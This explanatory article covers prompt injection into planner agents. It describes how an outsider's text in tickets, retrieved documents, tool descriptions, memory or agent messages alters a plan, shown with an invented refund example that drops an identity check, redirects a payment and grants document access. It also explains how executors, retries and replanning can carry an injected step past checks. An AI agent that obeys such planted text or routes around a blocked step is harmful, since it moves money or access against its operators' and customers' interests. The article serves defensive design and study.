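# Prompt injection into a planner agent and the unsafe actions that follow

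## What are planner agents, prompt injection and initiating events?

Prompt injection into a planner agent is an attack on AI systems in which one model plans the steps of a job and other agents or programs carry them out. An outsider places text where the planning model will read it, the model treats the text as an instruction, and the plan then contains a step that the people in charge of the system did not want. The executing agents run that step with whatever access their company has given them, which may let them pay out money, change who can open a file, or release new software. The attack combines two old weaknesses, that language models follow instructions from the wrong people and that automated systems pass errors from one step to the next.

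### Tool calls, planners and executors

A large language model only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary software such as a flight search, a calendar or a payments system, and give it a short description of each. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the values it requires, such as a city, a date and a number of passengers. A program outside the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result as text. An agent is a system that works this way over several steps, choosing each tool call in light of earlier results. Because the model never runs a tool itself, ordinary code could always block a request before it is carried out.

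Many systems give the choice of steps and their execution to separate components. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, a benchmark for testing such systems, describe the usual arrangement. The planner breaks the user's request into small sub-tasks and assigns them, and the executor carries them out by calling tools. Their illustration is a travel assistant. Suppose a user asks it for a weekend in Lisbon for two people, for no more than 800 euros. The planner picks out the dates, the destination, the party size and the budget, and writes a plan:

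1. Search for return flights for two on those dates.
2. Search for a double room for two nights.
3. Compare the combinations and keep those under 800 euros.
4. Book the cheapest.

The executor turns the first line into a call to the flight search, the second into a call to the hotel search, and so on. Only the last line changes anything outside the system. In the set-up Dong and colleagues test, the planner can also look at the results and plan again. It would need to do that here if the flights alone cost 790 euros.

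A planner can be a separate component or a role played by a model that also executes the plan. In the ReAct pattern, short for "reason and act", a single model decides on one step, calls the tool, reads the result and decides on the next, so the plan exists only as a running series of decisions. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) contrasts this reactive pattern with designs that separate planner and executor, and credits the separated designs with more predictable behaviour, lower cost and better reasoning. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on threats to AI agents, similarly distinguishes a lone agent, which plans with its own model and uses its own tools, from a multi-agent system, in which a central orchestrator assigns work to other agents.

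For prompt injection, the important difference between a single agent and a separate planner is which model holds the tools. In a single agent, the model that reads an outsider's text can also issue the refund. A separate planner may have no tools, in which case a bad plan does nothing until it reaches an executor. That handoff is a natural place for a check, but information can also be lost there. In one configuration that Dong and colleagues test, the executor keeps no history and works only from the planner's current instruction. Such an executor would receive an instruction to refund an order without seeing the email that led the planner to issue it.

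### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The operator is the company that sets up the system and gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt. Sotiropoulos distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model, typically in the chat window, and the attacker's text overrides the system prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in material that the model will read, such as an email, a PDF, a web page or the output of another agent.

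With the indirect route, the user can be innocent. Sotiropoulos gives an example modelled on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends a company an email containing a hidden instruction. Later, an employee makes an ordinary request for a summary of the thread, and the assistant goes on to send earlier messages and attachments outside the company, without the employee clicking on anything. Planners in business systems are exposed to this route because much of what they must read comes from customers, suppliers and the open web. All of that is untrusted text, meaning content that someone other than the operator or the authorised user could have written.

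The root cause of prompt injection is that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The system prompt, the user's request, the customer's email and the result of the last tool call all arrive as one long sequence of text, and the model generates its response from all of it. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail, unlike a rule in ordinary software. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Memory Poisoning and Cascading Failures in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a web guide for practitioners, uses terms from network engineering to explain that models cannot reliably tell control data, which governs their behaviour, from the content they are supposed to process. Sotiropoulos writes that agents "interpret text as intent".

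Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and careless programs inserted that text into the commands they sent to the database. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that text from a form could not run as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. A filter cannot simply remove everything that looks like an instruction, because people often want the model to act on instructions it finds. For example, a manager might reasonably tell an assistant to do what a client's email asks. Whether an instruction in that email is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the manager has authorised, and legitimate and illegitimate instructions may have identical wording.

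### Initiating events and event trees

The *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2013, defines an initiating event as one that disturbs the steady operation of a plant and could lead to an undesired condition. The glossary adds that such an event challenges normal operation and requires successful mitigation. One of its examples is the loss of a feedwater pump. This loss damages the reactor core only if the systems that should respond to it also fail.

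An event tree is a diagram of what can follow an initiating event. As the NRC's *Event tree* explains, it starts from the event, branches according to whether each plant system succeeds or fails in its function, and ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the core. The glossary entry uses a parachute jump as an example, with the jump from the aeroplane as the initiating event. The jumper lands safely if the main parachute opens, or if it fails and the reserve opens. The third path, in which both parachutes fail, ends in a casualty. Analysts put a probability on each branch to see how much each safeguard contributes to safety. The University of Idaho's *Event trees*, a textbook chapter, recommends the method especially for systems with several safeguards.

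The term "initiating event" suits an injection into a planner because the injected text, such as a sentence in a support ticket, can't move money or open files itself. It causes harm only if the planner turns it into a step, the executor runs the step and has the permissions for it, and any policy check (a rule in ordinary software that can block a tool call) or human reviewer lets it pass. Many injections can therefore reach a planner without any of them causing a loss. In a badly built system with nothing between the plan and the payment, the event tree has hardly any branches, and little else has to go wrong for an injection to cause a loss.

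The analogy with nuclear safety is imperfect because an attacker can tailor the wording and timing of a prompt injection to the safeguards, whereas a pump failure is not timed to coincide with an outage of its backup. Text that misleads the planner may also mislead a second model that checks the plan. Nuclear analysts worry about shared causes of failure too, but an attacker may be deliberately looking for one. An estimate that treats the safeguards as independent will therefore tend to be too optimistic.

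### OWASP's list and two versions of one accident

The best-known description of this accident, in which executors run an unsafe plan without checking it, is in a list from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. OWASP (2025) released the list, *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, in December 2025 and drew it up with more than 100 industry experts, researchers and practitioners. Entry ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers planted text that steers an agent towards somebody else's objectives. Entry ASI08, on cascading failures, covers what happens next, when one fault spreads through agents that depend on each other.

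Planner and executor coupling is one of the patterns in ASI08. The security company PointGuard AI summarises it in *OWASP ASI08* as a planner that emits unsafe steps which the executor runs automatically. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of one family of agent software, calls the same thing "fan-out" and stresses that executors expand one flawed planning decision into several actions. For example, one line in a plan telling an executor to refund the affected customers may become a separate payment for every customer on a list.

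Accounts differ on what made the planner write the bad step. In PointGuard AI's account, the planner hallucinates, meaning that the model produces a falsehood on its own. The planner also hallucinates in the refund example that OWASP's contributors wrote for an earlier public draft of ASI08. It wrongly states that the finance department has approved mass refunds, and the executor processes thousands of them. The example has no attacker, although the draft's general description allows for a compromised planner as well as a hallucinating one.

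SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM*, a guidance page for software developers that lists the OWASP document among its references, describes an attack on a planner agent. A company runs a planner, several executors, and further agents for compliance and reporting. An attacker slips a subtle instruction into the planner's input. The planner writes unsafe steps that still look reasonable, the executors run them automatically, and the actions spread to refunds, permissions and deployments (the release of software into live use). Each agent accepts the previous agent's output as sound. Retries and automatic repair routines then repeat the mistake until one bad instruction has caused a widespread incident. SecureFlag presents this as a scenario and gives no company, date or loss.

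The two cases differ in what caused the bad plan, but once the plan exists they unfold in nearly the same way. ASI08 covers how the fault spreads. Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a security vendor's guide, quotes OWASP as saying that the entry "focuses on the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". The guide lists six possible origins, including hallucination, prompt injection, a corrupted tool and poisoned memory. The example in the slides by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP list, allows for either cause. A hallucination or an injected alert leads a detection agent to report an attack that is not happening, and the defence agents downstream shut down services and isolate networks, causing the same outage in both cases.

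The causes still need separate treatment because they behave differently. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes how a model can commit early to something false, such as the existence of a file, then generate justifications that fit it, and end with a plan that is logically valid but disastrously wrong on the facts. Nobody chose that error, and it may well benefit no one, whereas an attacker chooses an injected step for its effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an injected instruction that leads an agent to leak credentials and then start unauthorised transactions, which clearly benefits the attacker. An attacker can also target the most useful step and reword the injection if it fails. Better factual accuracy in the planner should make hallucinated plans rarer, but it gives no assurance against injected ones. Keeping untrusted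 text away from the planner mainly helps against injection. A cap on the refunds an executor may issue without approval limits the damage from both, since it applies regardless of why the planner wrote the step.

The distinction also affects how to read incident counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented AI agent failures, applies OWASP's codes 964 times across 451 records, 350 of which have more than one code. It assigns ASI08 to any kind of fault that has spread beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. The number of ASI08 cases therefore does not show how many planners were injected. Finding those cases requires checking a record's other codes and then reading the record itself.

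In OWASP's launch material, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident or demonstration for six of them, including EchoLeak for goal hijack. They give cascading failures only one sentence, about false signals in automated pipelines, and name no case.

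## How can an outsider's text change a plan?

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026), a study of attacks on planners, represents planning as π = P(g, x), where g is the goal, x is the context and π is the plan. The context is everything in the planner's input apart from the goal, such as a retrieved document or the result of an earlier tool call. An attacker who cannot change g may still be able to add text, ε, to x. The context is then x ⊕ ε, where ⊕ means only that the added text appears alongside the rest. The resulting plan, P(g, x ⊕ ε), may differ from π even though the goal is the same.

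A planner that ignored x would be immune to this, but it would be useless for most jobs. A support planner, for example, has to read what the customer wrote to choose between a refund and a replacement. The customer's words should affect that choice, but not whether the system checks that the customer placed the order. P(g, x) does not separate these two kinds of influence. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, warn that shutting out untrusted sources altogether can deprive a system of information it needs for the task.

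Wang argues that an outsider's text does the most damage if it arrives before planning. In a plan of n steps, text that corrupts one tool call changes at most one step, while text that reaches the planner beforehand can change all n. This limit holds only if later steps do not depend on the corrupted one. In an agent that chooses each step based on the last result, one bad result can corrupt every later step.

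### Where the text gets in

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, divide an agent's context into the user's prompt, outside data, fixed background knowledge and stored history. For agents with a planner, they add the stored plan. Tool descriptions and messages from other agents are also part of the context.

The planner reads the request before it writes any steps, so anything in the request can shape the whole plan. In Wang's model, the attacker cannot influence the request, and Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a proposed agent design, also treat it as trusted. That assumption is fair when an employee instructs an internal assistant, but it fails when the user is a member of the public, as with a customer-service chatbot. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example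 of a customer who asks for a quote on a new car and tries to manipulate the chatbot into a large discount. Even an honest user may paste in text from an attacker's website without reading it closely.

Anyone who can email a company, file a ticket, edit a shared page or publish a website can put text in the documents that its agents retrieve. Some systems fetch these documents along with the request, so the planner reads them before planning. Others make the search a step of the plan, so the planner sees the text only if the results are returned to it. In one public demonstration that Chang and colleagues examine, the outsider's text was in an issue, a kind of bug report, in a public GitHub repository. When the user asked an agent to deal with the issue, the agent also copied information from private repositories into the public one. Senders inside an organisation can be a greater danger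 than strangers, because many systems label internal email as trusted and apply fewer restrictions to it.

Tool results overlap with documents, since a file or web page usually arrives as the result of a tool call, but they also include text such as the free-text fields of a customer record. Girrens and Wang distinguish an uncompromised tool that fetches text an attacker has planted from a compromised tool that returns whatever the attacker chooses. In designs where the planner can see tool results, it reads them between steps. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) found that text in tool results changed plans less often than text placed directly in the planning phase. This is mildly reassuring, because few outsiders can write directly there. Timing also seems to matter. Wang disguised injected text as tool output but added it before the planner had written anything, and it changed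 the plans of most of the nine models tested.

Stored memory carries text from one session into another. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes a system that searches its memory before each session and adds what it finds to the user's request before the model starts reasoning. Few outsiders can write to the memory store directly, although Patlan and colleagues point out that some agents keep it on the user's device or with a third-party service, where protection may be weaker. An outsider can instead get the agent to write the entry. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store a false memory about the user, which could influence later sessions after the original source was gone. By then the system may no longer have a record of where the entry came from. Chang and colleagues note that a stored rule from an untrusted document can return as trusted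 guidance.

Whoever supplies a tool writes its description. Many agents now find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, assume an attacker who publishes a new tool to an MCP registry or tampers with an existing open-source one. The planner reads the descriptions to choose a tool, so the text takes effect before any tool runs. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) adds that the model has no way to verify a description and generally accepts it as given. In one example, a description leads the model to call the attacker's tool after every other tool and pass it their results, whatever the user asked for.

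In a system with several agents, the planner also reads messages from the others. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of defences for MCP systems, defines agent communication poisoning as injecting false, misleading or incomplete messages into the channels that agents use to coordinate. An attacker could do this by taking over an agent or the channel. An uncompromised agent can do the same damage if it summarises a poisoned web page and includes the planted instruction, in which case the attacker needs no access to the system.

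Replanning gives outside text another chance to change the plan after execution begins. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) explains that planners often cannot set every step in advance, because the information for later steps appears only during execution or because a step fails. The planner then reads reports from the executing agents and rewrites the remaining steps. A malicious agent controls what its report contains and when it arrives, so it can insert, delete or alter sub-tasks, or keep the planner replanning endlessly. An executor that is not malicious can also pass on outside text. In the set-up that Dong and colleagues test, the executor's message to the planner includes its tools' responses, which can contain text from an outside document. A planner that wrote its first plan from the goal alone was protected from such text, but it loses that protection once it replans from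 these messages.

### Changed steps and changed values

Outside text can change a plan's control flow, meaning which steps the system takes and in what order, by adding, replacing, dropping or moving a step. For instance, it can move an identity check so that it comes after the payment it was supposed to guard. Outside text can also leave every step in place and change the data flow, meaning the values passed into those steps, such as an amount or an account number. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a user asks the agent to summarise an email and it sends one, which changes the control flow. In the second, a user asks it to delete a temporary folder and it deletes a system directory, using the right tool with the wrong value.

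An invented support ticket shows how these changes can combine. The sender reports that a 640-euro laptop arrived with a cracked screen and asks for a refund. The left-hand column shows the plan for an ordinary ticket, and the middle column shows the plan when the ticket also contains injected text that drops a check, redirects the refund and adds a step.

| Normal plan | Altered plan | Change |
|---|---|---|
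| 1. Find the order and confirm that the sender placed it. | 1. Find the order. | Check dropped |
| 2. Compare the claim with the returns policy. | 2. Compare the claim with the returns policy. | None |
| 3. Refund 640 euros to the card used for the purchase. | 3. Refund 640 euros to the bank account given in the ticket. | Wrong value |
| | 4. Give the sender access to the customer's order documents. | Step added |
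| 4. Confirm by email and close the ticket. | 5. Confirm by email and close the ticket. | None |

A program that compared the two lists of steps would detect the extra step and perhaps the missing check. If the text had changed only the account in step 3, the sequence of tools would be identical. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example in which a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss, and the assistant commits to a fixed plan of reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. Text in a calendar entry can still change the content of the email, even though it can't add a third step.

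Girrens and Wang point out that an attacker can supply a wrong value without an explicit malicious instruction. In their example, a user asks an agent to retrieve an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice carries an attacker's account number, the agent can follow exactly the steps the user intended and still pay the wrong party. A filter that searches the invoice for instructions may find none. Strictly speaking, an invoice with only a false account number is not prompt injection, because the model follows only the user's instructions. It is closer to ordinary invoice fraud, but it reaches the system by the same routes as prompt injection, and the executor pays it in the same way.

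False information can also alter the control flow. One of Wang's four attacks corrupts the facts the planner relies on instead of trying to replace its goal. For example, a planner that reads a false claim that a parcel never arrived may plan a refund, which would be proper if the claim were true.

### Why an altered plan can look reasonable

Every line of the altered plan for the laptop is something a support team might do. Customers change banks, and staff sometimes share documents with customers. A reviewer who saw only the plan, without the ticket or the company's refund rules, would find little to object to. Among Wang's attacks, the one based on false facts escaped notice most often. According to Wang, this was because each sub-task looked reasonable by itself even though the plan as a whole had moved away from the goal.

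A vague goal makes this easier because many different plans would satisfy it. Resolving a customer's complaint could involve a refund, a replacement, a voucher or a change to the account, while refunding one order to the original card allows far fewer plans. Wang compared four tasks and reports that, for one model, attacks on a financial report succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on a travel plan with specific destinations, dates and budgets.

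The idea is plausible, but this comparison only weakly supports it. The four tasks differ in other ways too. Wang also counted an attack as successful when a checking model flagged the outcome as unsafe or as drifting from the goal. If concrete goals make deviations easier to detect, as Wang argues, the checking model should have flagged more of the altered travel plans. The lower figure could mean that fewer plans changed or that the checking model missed more of the changes.

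The planner may also justify the injected step, much as a model that has committed to a false belief generates reasons that fit it. Liu and colleagues describe a successful attack as one in which the model mistakes the injected step for something the user's request requires. In their tests, the agent usually completed the user's task as well, so the user had no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

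Patlan and colleagues altered the stored plan of Agent-E, a web-browsing agent whose planner compares its progress with that plan after every step. The planner usually rejected steps unrelated to the user's task, but it was more likely to accept steps that looked like a natural continuation of it. According to *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, agents that wrote out a thought before each action often identified the injected action as out of place, though half of the attacks on them still succeeded.

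### Why models follow injected text

An outsider's text can change a plan partly because developers train models to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues found that the more capable models in their tests were often more vulnerable, and suggest that a model that attends to every detail of a tool description will attend to the attacker's details too. Some weaker models avoided harm only because they could not carry out the several steps the attack required. However, capability cannot be the whole explanation, because in Wang's tests the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 resisted every attack, while o1, another reasoning model, did not.

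Research on the internal workings of models gives a more specific account, based on the tags that mark each part of the input as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a passage's tag from a model's internal state. They trained the probes on the same web text under every tag so that the probes could not rely on style. They then placed text written in the style of a user under the tag for tool results. Across four models, the probes gave this text an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent of being user text. The models seemed to identify the source of the text mainly by its style.

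This measure also predicted whether an attack on an agent would succeed. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts where the command registered least as user text, and in 70 per cent where it registered most.

Models represent the difference between an instruction and data in some form. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small models the same command either as something to execute or as part of a note to summarise. A probe could tell the two apart even when the formatting was misleading, scoring about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then edited the part of the internal state that carries the distinction, to test whether this changed the model's choice of tool. In Qwen-2.5-7B,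 edits between layers 8 and 16 never changed the choice, while edits between layers 18 and 22 changed it in 82 to 98 per cent of cases. A model may therefore represent the distinction well before the layers where it can affect the model's action. This does not necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues, who tested text whose style conflicted with its tag, because the prompts in this experiment stated openly what the model should do with the command.

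*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. A probe could detect an attack from the first layer onwards. Replacing the model's internal state with one from runs that had resisted an attack made little difference until the late layers, where it usually stopped the model from complying. But most of these attacks arrived in the user's message. In the main test of indirect injection, the replacement worked no better than random noise of the same size, so the result may not carry over to the documents and tool results that planners read. Yu and colleagues found that edits that reduced attacks through one channel, such as tool results, worked less well on another, such as memory.

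Attention heads determine which earlier text a language model draws on. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how these models work, describes how some of them shift from the original instruction to the injected text during an attack. This shift can help to detect an attack, but it does not by itself explain why the model gives the injected text authority.

Researchers also disagree about what models learn from training against injection. The survey cites 2024 work in which models trained to prioritise some instructions over others also resisted types of attack absent from their training. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly memorise known attack patterns, and point to human testers who still break models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Both could be right if the training carries over to some new attacks but fails against a person who keeps rewording the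 text.

The studies by Ye, Yu, Wen and their colleagues all examined the internals of open models with at most about 120 billion parameters, working as chatbots or single agents. None examined the internals of a planner while it wrote a plan for separate executors. It is therefore unknown whether a planner adopts an injected step because it misidentifies who wrote the text, because the step appears useful for the goal, or both.

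## Why do executors carry out an unsafe step?

An executor runs an injected step because the step arrives as an ordinary instruction from the planner and the executor has permission to carry it out. For example, the third step of the altered laptop plan refunds 640 euros to the bank account given in the ticket. A conventional program converts that line into a payment request without evaluating it. An executor built on a language model could in principle refuse, but it may not receive the information that would give it a reason to.

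### What is lost at the hand-over

The executor may receive only one line of the plan, with an order number, an amount and an account number, and none of the ticket. That line doesn't show that the account number came from whoever wrote the ticket, or that the wider job was to settle a claim by the person who bought the laptop. An executor given the source of the account number could hold the payment until someone confirmed it, and one given the wider job could compare the account with the buyer's card.

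Longer chains of agents can lose more information about what the user allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails asks for a payment. The assistant passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave it permission only to read. The finance agent then calls the payment service with a valid credential. The service makes the payment because it can authenticate the caller, meaning that it can confirm which software sent the request, but has no way to check whether the user authorised the payment.

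In some commercial software, subagents get full access but only part of the context. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, an agent can delegate tasks to subagents that have their own contexts but inherit the configured MCP tools and their credentials. Separate contexts have a security benefit, since a subagent that never reads the ticket can't be misled by the rest of its text. But the subagent also has less information to judge the one instruction it does receive.

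The outsider's text can also gain priority when the planner passes it to the executor. The planner receives the text in a ticket or a tool result, which developers train models to rank below a user's instructions. But the executor often receives the planner's message in place of a user's prompt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, points out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

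One partial remedy is to restrict what can pass between agents. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to extract only specific fields from outside material, such as a choice from a fixed list, instead of passing on free text. It adds that this reduces the risk but does not remove it. In the laptop refund, for example, the form may well have a field for an account number, and the attacker's number would fit there as well as the customer's.

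Testing each agent separately can miss the problem. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, found that outside content could hijack multi-agent systems built on 2024 models even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection.

A reviewing agent may also not know where a claim came from. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, placed a reviewer between a research agent and an executor and ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. In one condition, the research agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the reviewer judged a summary without knowing its source. The reviewer approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also rejected about half of the safe ones, apparently because the forged approval looked suspicious. All the agents used the same model,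 so a reviewer using a different model might behave differently.

In another condition, Safin and colleagues replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged an approval for every task. With no further check, the executor ran every unsafe task. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since the executor had no other grounds for refusing. When ordinary software also compared each action with a separate policy, the executor ran none of the unsafe tasks, even though every approval was still forged. Digitally signing the approvals did not by itself help against an attacker who held the signing key. A signature can confirm who issued an approval, but not whether the rules permit the action.

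### The confused deputy problem

Security researchers call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. Tymshare kept its billing information in the same directory.

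One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the file. Customers could not open the billing file directly, but they could overwrite it through the compiler just by giving its name.

Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission to write in the directory. From then on, the compiler had authority both from the customer who ran it and from that permission, and it could not tell the operating system which authority applied to which file.

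The laptop refund has the same structure. The sender of the ticket supplies an account number, and the executor supplies the permission to pay. That permission often belongs to a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person, and it may cover refunds on every order. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for agents, notes that delegating a task passes on authority as well as data.

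Running the agent with the user's own rights solves only part of the problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy failure as one in which the agent may access a target that the user may not. Formally, (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R, where the set R lists who may access what. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up in a personnel database that the employee cannot open. An agent limited to the employee's rights could not open the database either.

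Suppose a support manager, who may refund any order, runs an agent with the same rights, and a ticket contains an injected instruction to issue a refund. The manager and the agent both have permission to issue it, so there is no confused deputy under this definition, even though the manager never asked for the refund. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers this case: injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. The user's rights then limit how much harm the agent can do, but an administrator's rights may still allow a lot of harm.

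Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, each of which identifies a particular thing and carries the right to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but a customer with no right to the billing file could not have given it a capability for that file. In the laptop example, the executor would receive only the right to refund one order to the card used for the purchase. *DelegateGuard* applies a similar rule to agents, so each delegation can narrow the authority passed on but never add to it.

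This works only if the attacker cannot influence which rights the job receives. If the planner requests those rights after reading the ticket, the ticket can affect the request. Surapani and colleagues raise this problem for systems that derive permissions from a task's wording, since a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. *DelegateGuard* instead has a trusted component set the initial limits from the user's authorisation.

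Writers disagree about how far the comparison with Hardy's compiler holds. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, whereas language models are "inherently confusable". The compiler's code fixed the purpose of each file and lacked only a way to state which authority applied. A language model works out the purpose from text that the attacker may have partly written. David C therefore advises designers to assume, as a worst case, that an attacker has direct access to the model's tools. This assumption is a sensible basis for setting permissions, but it does not indicate how often an attack will succeed.

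### How one plan becomes many actions

One line of a plan can become a payment for every customer on a list, and the length of that list may depend on a search the executor has not run yet. A person who reads the plan beforehand may therefore not know how many payments it will cause.

People often approve plans instead of individual actions. In its discussion of trustworthy agents, Anthropic explains that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore offers a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan before anything happens and can still intervene later. Users may well pay closer attention to a single plan, but one approval can then cover any number of payments.

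Delegation speeds up the damage. OpenAI's software lets up to six subagents run at once by default, in addition to the agent that coordinates them. Six subagents sharing a list of refunds could process it well before anyone reads the first complaint. Each hand-over is also another chance to lose track of where the instruction came from.

Retries can make an executor repeat an action. If a payment service responds too slowly and the executor sends the request again, the service may pay twice unless both requests carry the same reference number, which would let it recognise the duplicate. Retries also give an unsafe request more chances to pass a check whose answers vary between attempts. If the check misses an unsafe request 10 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

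Replanning can also lead to an unsafe action after a check has blocked one, even if the check always gives the same answer. When a check blocks a refund, the executor may report only that the step failed. A planner that treats this as an ordinary failure will look for another way to reach the same goal, perhaps by issuing a voucher. The injected text may still be in the planner's context when it writes the new plan.

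A half-finished plan or a saved queue of jobs, like a false memory, can keep the attack going after someone has deleted the ticket. Stopping the planner may not be enough either, because *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that delegated agents can keep running after their supervisor has stopped. Surapani and colleagues point out that a credential can also remain valid after the task that justified it has ended.

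All of these are ordinary features of automation, so the resulting actions are hard to tell apart from legitimate work. SecureFlag lists some warning signs, including a sudden spread of actions, repeated identical requests and agents that keep triggering each other.

### A worked event tree

An event tree can combine these steps into a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 support tickets a month, 5 of which contain injected text. One in five of those alters the plan, which gives one altered plan a month. That plan contains 40 refunds. These figures, and those for the safeguards below, are illustrative.

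The expected number of wrongful refunds is E = n × a × m × r, where n is the number of tickets with injected text, a is the share of those tickets that alter a plan, m is the share of altered plans that the check misses, and r is the number of refunds paid for each missed plan. Without a check, m is 1.

| Safeguards | Calculation | Expected wrongful refunds per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 0.2 × 1 × 40 | 40 |
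| A check that misses 10 per cent of altered plans | 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 40 | 4 |
| The same check and a cap of 3 refunds per plan | 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 | At most 0.3 |

Ten average months would bring 50 tickets with injected text and 10 altered plans. The check would stop nine plans and miss one, which would lead to 40 refunds without the cap or 3 with it. Without the cap, an average of 4 refunds a month means no refunds in most months and 40 in a month when the check misses a plan. The last figure in the table is a maximum because, when a plan exceeds the cap, the system could hold the entire plan for review instead of paying the first three refunds.

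The calculation assumes that the executor has permission to make all 40 payments, that nobody stops or recovers them, and that the check accepts or rejects each plan as a whole. The result would be much higher if the check examined each refund separately, with an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each one, and the cap counted only the refunds that passed. An executor that tried all 40 would then get about 2.7 wrongful refunds through on average, nine times the figure in the table. The cap would do little because the executor could keep trying until three had passed.

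The cap must also cover retries and new plans. If the count restarts whenever the planner rewrites the plan, an original plan and four rewrites could result in 15 refunds.

The 10 per cent miss rate is probably the least safe assumption about the safeguards, because an attacker who finds wording that gets past them once can reuse it. In the experiment by Safin and colleagues, the compromised reviewer approved everything. A company that measures a 10 per cent miss rate on known attacks could therefore face a miss rate close to 100 per cent on a new one.

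E is the product of four factors, so doubling any one of them doubles E. The most important estimates are therefore the ones that could be wrong by the largest multiple. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Changed estimate | Check only | Check and cap |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 0.3 |
| 50 tickets with injected text instead of 5 | 40 | 3 |
| Every injected text alters the plan | 20 | 1.5 |
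| The check misses every altered plan | 40 | 3 |
| The altered plan contains 400 refunds instead of 40 | 40 | 0.3 |

The total of 10,000 tickets does not affect the result once the number with injected text is known. That number is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how many tickets attackers decide to send, and a cap on each plan does not limit it. If attackers sent 500 such tickets, the same assumptions would give 100 altered plans. Ten of those would pass the check and pay up to 30 refunds in total, so the company would also need a limit across all plans. By comparison, the share of injected texts that alter a plan can raise the result at most fivefold, because it is already assumed to be one in five.

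The number of refunds in an altered plan matters a great deal unless there is a cap, which makes it almost irrelevant. Another advantage is that the company chooses the cap, while it has to estimate the other figures. The drawback is that a legitimate plan to refund 200 customers after a product recall would need separate approval.

The check also has a drawback that the tree leaves out. If it wrongly stopped 1 per cent of ordinary plans, staff would review about 100 legitimate plans a month to catch, on average, slightly less than one altered plan. They might start approving flagged plans without looking closely.

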